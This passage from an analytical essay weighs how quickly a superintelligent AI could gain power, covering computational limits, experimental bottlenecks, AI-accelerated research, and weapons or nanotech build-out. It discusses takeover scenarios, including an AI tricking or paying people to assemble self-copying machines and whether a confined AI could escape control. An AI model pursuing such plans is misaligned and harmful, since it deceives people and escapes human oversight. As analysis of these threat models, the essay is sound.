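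The 99% applies only to a plan that has to work within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. It doesn't cover other ways of making such machines or of taking control, and titotal does not conclude that an AI could never take over the world.

The usual reply is that approximations are often good enough. An engineer can choose materials whose behaviour is easy to predict and leave a margin for error, much as a pinball player chooses reliable ramps. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without calculating every force between the atoms. Rough calculations also help researchers choose experiments. If a quick method rules out 90% of 1,000 candidate materials and a slower one rules out 90% of the rest, a laboratory needs to make only ten. titotal accepts this use of simulation, which reduces the number of experiments but doesn't eliminate them.

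Approximations also keep improving. In 2023, titotal doubted that machine learning would make the underlying calculations more accurate, but didn't rule it out. In 2025, Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a machine-learning version of the central approximation in these methods. It predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms about as accurately as good experiments measure it, using about as much computation as ordinary fast methods. That is a much easier task than predicting a weapon's effect on a human body, but it shows that physics doesn't fix accuracy at the level one generation of methods reaches.

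A quantum computer could avoid the memory problem, because 300 reliable quantum bits can hold the state of 300 two-state particles. But some calculations about those particles, such as finding the arrangement with the lowest energy, can be very hard even for a quantum computer.

No computer can make up for missing facts. To work out the band gap of a piece of silicon, it would need to know which impurities the silicon contains. titotal also imagines an AI that has to guess an employee's password after chatting with them for a week. Ten lower-case letters and digits allow about 3.7 million billion passwords, and the AI could rule out many of them as unlikely. But if the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which never came up in the conversation, the AI can only try common names for cats.

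### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Mathematics seems to offer an even more general limit. The standard example is 3-SAT, the logic problem that OpenAI's model worked on in October 2026. It is like having a row of on/off switches and a list of rules that each involve no more than three of them. One rule might require switch 4 to be on or switch 7 to be off (or both). The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to try, although checking any one of them is easy.

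P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe P and NP are different, but nobody had proved it by December 2026. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and many problems in scheduling, routing and design are at least as hard as 3-SAT.

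This suggests a limit on AI. If good planning means solving such problems, and each extra switch doubles the time needed, then a mind with a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more switches.

The argument has a gap, because "hard" here means only that no fast method works on every possible puzzle. Practical problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem of this type, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-making problem. Other fast methods guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest for ordinary distances. The commenter who defended pinball players mentions arguments that NP makes dangerous AI impossible, and calls them bad for this reason.

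People face the same hard problems and still build aircraft and run airlines. A competitor would need better solutions than theirs, not perfect ones.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, 3-SAT might not be as slow as it looks. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it is. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, says that there is some constant *ε* greater than zero for which no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* switches in a time proportional to

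2^(*εn*)

The constant could be tiny but would have to be greater than zero. A better method might in effect try every combination of only a tenth or a hundredth of the switches, but that fraction couldn't keep shrinking toward zero as puzzles got larger.

In October 2026 AI systems proved the hypothesis false. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report, says that models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached almost the same result on the same day, October 16, and that both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Both methods count all the solutions in a time of

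2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

where the *O* stands for multiplication by some constant that the formula leaves out. Because √log *n* eventually outgrows log log *n*, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. Counting solutions is much easier when a puzzle splits into independent parts. If 100 switches form two groups of 50 and no rule involves both groups, a computer can count each group's solutions separately and multiply the results, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the method gradually changes their rules until they do.

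Suppose a puzzle has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the second rule uses a mixture of switches 2 and 3 in place of switch 2, with a dial *T* that sets the proportions, the count becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the rules share no switches and can be counted separately, giving 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of −2, the method can follow the line back to *T* = 0 and get the correct answer, 5. For large puzzles the line becomes a more complicated curve, and most of the difficulty is in finding enough points and slopes with little computation.

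### What the refutation changed

Researchers had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast solution. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assumed it, according to Interia. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought the result might affect about 50 of his own papers (NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). The conclusions of these papers could still be true, but the papers have lost the assumption that supported them.

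Much of this work may need only small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The new methods aren't that fast, since √log *n* grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. They show that many of the old results still hold under this assumption, with slightly weaker bounds. But the assumption is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what to use if it fails.

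The new methods also speed up other problems in theory. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to any computation that an imaginary machine could do by always guessing correctly. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several network problems for which no comparable method is known, mostly because the solution has to be a single connected piece. Describing that requirement as a 3-SAT puzzle adds so many switches that the saving disappears.

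For now, none of this makes a computer faster at any real puzzle. The formula leaves out a constant, which determines how large a puzzle must be before the new method is worthwhile. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 2, OpenAI's general method would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10³² switches. If it were 3, the puzzle would need about 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the actual constants through one of the proofs, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The smallest puzzle that would benefit there is so large that writing down its size takes more than a billion binary digits.

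Anthropic's method is also impractical. Majdoddin improved it in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), but found that even the improved version would overtake the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ (10¹²⁶) rules in a relatively favourable case. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar methods can't help with general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so a practical version would need a new idea.

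Methods like this are common in computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI's model also found a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*²·²⁵ steps, compared with *n*³ for the method taught in schools. Much of the world's computing consists of this kind of multiplication, including most of the computing needed to run AI. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

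The refutation gives each side some support. Sceptics can point out that overturning a famous limit changed almost nothing outside theoretical computer science. Impagliazzo said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for most people. But many experts had relied on this limit for 27 years, and it was wrong. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it, told the same interviewer that he felt vindicated. An argument that AI will hit a limit is weaker if the limit is a conjecture than if it follows from well-tested physics.

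### How much room is left above people?

The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts that no mind can override the laws of physics. It argues that this is little comfort, because some people already do things that others would have thought impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a 19-foot panorama of New York from memory after a 20-minute helicopter flight. Magnus Carlsen has played chess against ten people at once while blindfolded.

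The essay's other two examples involve power over people. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kept control of a drug empire from prison. The essay presents his case as a warning to anyone who hopes to confine a superintelligence.

Readers disputed most of these examples. Rainbolt's best-known video shows a selection of his most impressive guesses, and he attributes his skill largely to practice. A surrounded robber may have good reasons to surrender anyway. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was in prison, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, so money and connections may explain the example better than intelligence does. One reader noted that a camera can do what Wiltshire did and a chess program can do what Carlsen did, but owning both does not make anyone powerful.

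Another reader thought the essay understated its case, because a person with one extraordinary skill fits into ordinary life, but an AI might have all such skills at once and run thousands of copies. This seems a better argument than the individual examples, although it assumes that one system can acquire all these skills. The examples show that intuition is a poor guide to what physics permits, but not that a clever enough mind could invent new technology quickly, since none of these people invented anything.

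How far a superintelligence could surpass people depends on the task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. People had thousands of years to improve at Go and still turned out to be far below the best possible play. Nobody knows where designing medicines or running a military campaign falls between these extremes, and the general limits on energy, prediction and computation are too loose to settle it.

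Resources can matter more than skill, even where there is plenty of room for greater skill. In the LessWrong discussion about pinball, one commenter notes that a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. The commenter infers that people could control an AI by limiting its information and its means of acting. Another replies that an AI only needs to beat humans, not physics, and that people who aren't worried are giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

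## How much would waiting for experiments slow a faster mind?

A superintelligence that could calculate most of what it needed would still sometimes have to run an experiment and wait for the result. For a very fast mind doing science, experiments would probably be the bottleneck, so its progress would depend on how many it could avoid or shorten.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes *W* years of thinking and *E* years of experiments, and the two take turns. If a mind thinks *s* times as fast as people and needs only 1/*q* of the experiment time, the project takes

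*W*/*s* + *E*/*q*

A ten-year project might involve six years of thought and four of experiments. A mind that thinks 50 times faster would finish the thinking in about six weeks, but the experiments would still take four years, so the project would take 4.12 years, or 2.4 times faster. If the mind also needed only a quarter of the experiment time, the project would take 1.12 years, or about nine times faster.

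| Thinking speed | Same experiments | A quarter of the experiment time | A twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 1.9 times faster | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 50 times | 2.4 | 8.9 | 31 |
| A million times | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |

If the experiments stay the same, thinking a million times faster than a human instead of 50 times faster saves almost no additional time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

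A fast thinker can use extra thought to reduce the number of experiments it needs. Suppose that cutting the experiments in the ten-year project to a quarter takes ten times as much thinking. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 1.2 years and the whole project runs 4.5 times as fast, compared with about nine times if the cut required no extra thinking. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about two days and the project runs almost ten times as fast. Extreme speed can therefore be valuable, provided that more thinking does reduce the need for tests.

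The formula describes a single project. A field can also run more projects at once, which produces more discoveries per year even if each takes as long as before. But this requires more laboratories as well as more thought.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks experiments would hold a superintelligence back a great deal. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence limits progress "thinkism". In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist. Somebody has to run experiments to get it, and contradictory results lead to more experiments. With living things, each round takes days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism.

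Kelly makes the same point about physics, writing that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". The Higgs boson is a good example, since physicists predicted it in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around.

He accepts that simulations can help researchers choose which experiments to run. But he argues that a simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and that its designers have to test it against the real process, at the speed that process runs. This argument is better than his claim about physicists, because physicists can sometimes learn something new without a new machine. For example, researchers reanalyzed data from JADE, a German collider experiment that ended in 1986, and used later theory to get better measurements of the force that holds atomic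 nuclei together.

Kelly's view is closer to the supplement's than their tone suggests. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and rejects only the idea of instant discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even very intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait. They and Kelly disagree mostly about the size of *q*, which neither side estimates.

### Learning more from old data

The supplement's first method is to think harder about existing observations, which may already contain the answer. The two years that Einstein lost to a mistake are one example. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's argument, gives others. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight with people on board was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but people didn't use them to see cells until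 the seventeenth century.

AI has made this kind of search much easier. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a set of tools called BootLoops with Anthropic's Claude and looked for uses for the same calculations in other sciences. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that this produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. One analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and found evidence of gene conversion, a process in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one.

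Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that many of the early results were correct but uninteresting, and that experts had to steer the work towards questions that mattered to their fields. An ecologist said other ecologists would probably be unimpressed by one finding, then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also thinks real progress still depends on gathering and checking data. The 36 manuscripts show how fast AI can work through old data, but their number is weak evidence of how many experiments they made unnecessary.

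Reading can also suggest a treatment without showing that it works. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil affects the blood and another described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painfully cold fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A superintelligence might find thousands of such connections in a day, but it would still need trials to learn which treatments work.

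Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, found a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. If developing a drug takes ten years, eliminating three months of that work saves 2.5% of the time. The saving is much larger if the AI also chooses better candidates, because then fewer trials fail.

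### Faster tests that stand in for slow ones

Researchers often replace a slow test with a quicker one that they expect to give the same result. In the 1990s, trials of HIV drugs began to measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. This worked well and greatly shortened the trials. But, as Kelly would expect, the quicker test depended on slow research done first. Researchers trusted the measurement because they had already followed infected people for years and found that those with more virus became ill sooner.

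A substitute can also be badly misleading. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to steady their heartbeats. A large American trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose heartbeats they had already steadied. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. A smarter researcher might have suspected the danger, but the heartbeat measurements alone did not reveal it.

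Researchers can study ageing faster by using animals with short lives instead of people. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* lives for two or three weeks, so an experiment can cover its whole life in a month. In 1993, Cynthia Kenyon and her colleagues found that changing one gene could double the worm's lifespan. Three decades later, nobody had a drug proven to extend human life in this way, partly because people differ so much from worms and partly because testing such a drug on people takes so long.

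### Many tests at once

Running tests in parallel saves time when one test does not depend on the result of another. In 2014 researchers in Boston disabled about 18,000 different genes in one large batch of cancer cells, usually one gene per cell, then added a cancer drug. They read the survivors' DNA to see which missing genes had helped cells resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares's list also includes this method of combining thousands of experiments into one and using a computer to separate the results. The researchers could test all 18,000 genes in the time needed to test one, but the cells still needed about two weeks with the drug, so no single result came sooner.

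Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. They note that its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and that better methods and equipment helped it finish two years early and $300 million under budget. Finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speed-up of only about 15%. The project also left about 8% of the genome unread, and that part wasn't completed until 2022.

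The pace within the project is better evidence for them. The project produced most of the first draft in about fifteen months, ending in mid-2000. By then a private company, Celera, was competing with the public project. Celera skipped the slow step of mapping where each piece of DNA belonged. It broke the genome into millions of random fragments, read them, and used computers and some of the public project's data to work out how they fitted together. So computation replaced a good deal of laboratory work.

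Reading DNA was especially easy to speed up because researchers could split it into millions of pieces and add more machines. Finding out what the genes do has taken much longer, because it often means changing a gene and waiting to see what happens to a cell, an animal or a patient.

Thinking is even easier to separate from testing in the development of Covid-19 vaccines. In January 2020, Moderna finalised its vaccine design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Given the research that already existed, an infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of about 340.

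The same case shows how much people can shorten the testing. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Moderna overlapped stages that companies usually do one after another, and gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. Such a trial ends when enough people have fallen ill to compare the two groups, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. But adding volunteers could not have shown in 2020 how well the vaccine would protect people in 2022.

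Most of that speed came from money, volunteers and a widespread epidemic. *Think Twice* makes a similar comparison with the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within six years. It guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. That guess is high, because radar and jet engines were already under development by 1939. Governments also spent far more on research, which an AI could do only if it controlled similar resources.

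### Building for several outcomes

Someone who does not know which theory is right can sometimes build a device that works either way. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 had a clock with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, almost exactly as relativity predicted, and then switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares write, slightly inaccurately, that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

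Governments did something similar in 2020 when they paid companies to manufacture several vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked. They wasted some money but did not have to wait for trial results to start production.

The number of versions this method requires grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. One yes-or-no uncertainty requires two versions of a device, but ten independent ones can require 1,024. Engineers can sometimes make one design that tolerates many possibilities, such as a bridge much stronger than it needs to be. That is harder with a drug, because a dose large enough to work in every patient might poison some of them.

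Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails, while space probe engineers think very carefully before launch and equip the probe with instruments they can use in several ways. This is good evidence that people can substitute thought for trials when they have to. However, engineers understand the physics of space probes well. Drug developers have just as strong a reason to think before an expensive trial, and most of the drugs they test on people still fail.

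### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposed a more general way of thinking about bottlenecks in October 2024. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, or how much one more unit of something adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds to a task and what else the task needs. The bottlenecks his essay lists are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics.

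AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei as still expecting very fast progress in biology, with powerful AI making discoveries at least ten times as fast and fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. In the ten-year project with four years of experiments, a tenfold gain requires the experiments to take less than one year instead of four, however fast the AI thinks. Amodei's AI could plausibly help with that, because he imagines it doing a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods of measurement and directing people in the laboratory. He was also predicting progress across all of biology, which could come partly from running more projects at once.

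Events since then fit Amodei's framework but are a weak test of his prediction. In 2026 AI made its most dramatic advances in mathematics, where a proof requires almost nothing besides thought and computers. Biology did not speed up tenfold, but his five-to-ten-year period would start only once powerful AI existed. He also expected AI's work on improving AI to have a smaller effect than many people imagined, because of diminishing returns to intelligence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

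### What scientists reported in 2026

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it gets research tasks done faster. But faster tasks may not make science much faster. If AI saved seven hours of a 45-hour week, a scientist would do the same work only about 1.2 times as fast. And if AI made hypotheses easy to produce while tests stayed slow, untested ideas would pile up and the bottleneck would move to testing and checking.

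Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a shift of this kind, in which AI agents do in minutes some of the reading and analysis that took scientists hours or days. It calls the result a new "validation bottleneck".

Scientists mostly use AI for work they can do on a computer. Liao and colleagues studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' time but made up only 11.5% of the sessions in the ordinary version of Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on the study.

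Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much more science the same budget could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results:

| Field | With AI as it was in 2026, widely adopted | With all non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work took as long as it does now and everything else took no time, the simple formula would give a speedup of at most 2.5 times, so Anthropic's model must include some further saving. The model also leaves out part of the cost of equipment and materials, and it does not fully account for the quality of the hypotheses. All the figures are projections, and nobody has observed gains of this size.

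### Robots in the laboratory

An automated laboratory could shorten the physical part of the work. Robots can work all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as a person who works 40. This could cut the time for steps that wait for human hands to a quarter, as in the ten-year example, but it wouldn't speed up steps that wait for cells to grow.

GPT-5's robotic laboratory is the clearest success so far, averaging about 200 experiments a day, but the task suited robots well. Each experiment involved mixing small amounts of liquid, waiting for a reaction and measuring how much protein it made.

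Checking the results can become the next bottleneck. In 2023, scientists at Berkeley announced that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. In a dispute that lasted months, other chemists went through the X-ray data and argued that the software had misidentified the products and that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

Few companies had seen benefits of this kind by 2026. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% found AI useful for regulatory paperwork and 1% found it useful in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living cells. In March, Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for having robots run it. Services like this could help an AI as much as a human scientist, since neither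 would need to own a laboratory.

### Why AI research is a favourable case

If faster thinking speeds up any experimental science, it should speed up AI research, where experiments run on computers and have none of the delays that come from cells or patients. An AI agent can write the code for a new training method, start the test and read the score without anyone touching equipment. It can also try an idea on a small model before spending money on a large one.

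METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research.

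Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, progress only doubled while researchers' productivity rose twelvefold. The bottleneck formula can use these two figures to calculate the share of the original work that did not speed up at all.

| Source of the estimate | Researchers' gain | Overall gain | Share that does not speed up |
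|---|---|---|---|
| A METR researcher's guess, July 2026 | 3.5 times | 2 times | 30% |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | About 40 times | 2 times | 49% |
| Staff reports and METR's measurement | 12 times | 1.9 times | 48% |
| Yudkowsky's guess in his reply to Chollet | 1,000 times | 50 times | 2% |

The July guess comes from a note by METR (2026), which explains that AI research needs computing power as well as labour, so making researchers faster helps only partly. Anthropic's earlier estimate appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its author doubts the estimate and thinks a fortyfold gain in researchers' speed would far more than double the rate of progress.

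The third row is shaky. People are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, and METR measured progress over a year in which most staff did not yet have the newest model. If the 48% were accurate, even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast, so the acceleration would be almost over. METR saw no sign of that. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

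METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. A model could improve at these twice as fast without improving at the same rate at choosing a laboratory's next experiment.

Tests on large models are still slow, and a thousand copies of an AI researcher would have to share the same chips. They could look for ways to learn more from smaller tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Beyond that, they would need more chips to be manufactured.

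## How fast could it build weapons and industry that do not yet exist?

An AI that ran short of chips would need somebody to build more chip factories, and most new weapons would need new factories too. The atomic bomb is a useful guide to how long this takes, because people went from a scientific discovery to a working weapon in under seven years and left good records of what delayed them.

### From fission to the bomb

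In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon realised that uranium nuclei had split in two. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery.

For the first 50 of those months, the work was mostly theory, small experiments and persuasion. The American government began with a grant of $6,000. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, which helped convince governments that the weapon was practical. The US Army took charge in 1942, and in February 1943 builders broke ground on the first large uranium plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

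Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) gives the Manhattan Project's spending up to the end of 1945:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
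| Overheads and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% |

Los Alamos and the separate research budget together cost about 8% of the total, while the two big industrial sites cost 84%.

Suppose a superintelligence had advised a willing government from the day of the discovery, and builders had broken ground at once. If everything after that had taken as long as it really did, the test would have come after 29 months, which is only 2.7 times faster. To do much better, the superintelligence would have had to speed up the plants themselves.

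Better thinking could have helped with that too. The project built several kinds of plant at the same time because nobody knew which would work best, so a better-informed planner could have concentrated on one or two. Engineers also got around a copper shortage by borrowing about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets at Oak Ridge.

But some delays had little to do with thinking. By May 1945 Los Alamos had its uranium bomb ready except for the uranium, which Oak Ridge had not finished producing. Other delays arose because scientists could learn some facts only from a working plant. Los Alamos had planned a simple design for its plutonium bomb, but in 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor proved unsuitable for that design, so the laboratory had to switch to a much harder one. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned of this a year earlier, but nobody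 could check until a reactor had made enough plutonium to measure.

In September 1944 the first big reactor at Hanford shut down soon after starting because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons. The staff overcame the problem by adding more uranium. They had room for it because DuPont's engineers had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which the history of the atomic bomb runs ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test. (A tenth of the real interval is closer to 240.) At that pace, Oak Ridge would have had less than three months to build its plants from bare ground and enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

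### Machines built from molecules

The most ambitious claim about superintelligence is that it could do without factories by designing machines the size of molecules, getting ordinary suppliers to make the first ones, and using those to build the rest.

The idea of such machines comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler. Living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to join small molecules into proteins. In 1981 Drexler proposed that people could design proteins to serve as crude tools, then use those to build better tools from tougher materials. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes "assemblers", machines that would position reactive molecules precisely and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be 2³⁶, or about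 69 billion, after ten hours.

In Yudkowsky's version of this plan, an AI orders the proteins over the internet and gets somebody to combine them, through payment or trickery. *AGI Ruin* presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better. His best evidence that such machines are possible is that bacteria copy themselves, some of them in about 20 minutes. He also argues that a designer could improve on evolution, because a protein keeps its shape mostly through weak forces, while much stronger bonds hold diamond together.

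The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving. Smalley added that one assembler would be too slow to be useful, because even at a billion atoms a second it would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond. This last objection fails if assemblers can copy themselves, since 33 doublings would produce enough to make the diamond in a day.

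Drexler replied that ribosomes and enzymes build precisely without a separate manipulator for each atom, and that his machines would press reactive molecules together with a rigid tool. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make things like steel or computer chips. His objection points to the least developed part of Drexler's plan, getting from soft machines in water to hard ones that work without it. It doesn't show that the later machines are impossible, because Drexler wanted to use proteins only as a first stage.

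Experiments have not settled the question. In 2003, a Japanese team used a mechanical tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, so atoms sticking to the tool does not always prevent their placement. In 2006, a US National Research Council review concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate atomic-scale manufacturing might become, and recommended more experiments.

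titotal looked for later progress in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own term, and the closest real research was a plan by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle to build diamond by placing a few atoms at a time. They had simulated many of the steps on computers. Philip Moriarty, a British physicist who had criticised Drexler's ideas, won a grant in 2008 to try some of the steps in a laboratory, but the project never managed to build diamond this way. titotal concluded that the research had stalled and that such machines were nowhere near, without ruling them out.

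Few people have tried to build these machines, so the lack of progress is weak evidence that they are impossible. For the same reason, a superintelligence would inherit very little practical experience with them. Yudkowsky's first step has become easier since AlphaFold, and researchers now design new proteins that fold as intended, but building a machine that builds other machines is much harder. Unless the AI could calculate every later step, which titotal thinks is extremely unlikely, it would need a laboratory and repeated attempts.

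### Robots from car factories

Kokotajlo and Alexander describe a slower route in AI 2027, a scenario they wrote with three colleagues and published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027 and then builds a robot economy. Kokotajlo told Patel that the AIs in the scenario can't work everything out in advance and have to learn from real factories. He expects them to learn quickly because about a million of them would be thinking at least 50 times faster than people and getting more out of each experiment. American companies would follow their instructions because the government wanted to beat China.

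Alexander explained why he thinks they could be making a million robots a month after about a year. OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla, so it could afford to buy their factories. In the Second World War, the car industry took about three years to go from the first decision to producing a bomber an hour. It made many silly mistakes along the way, and Alexander thinks a superintelligence with government support might be three times faster. (A note in AI 2027 has the conversion going about five times faster, but calls this very uncertain.)

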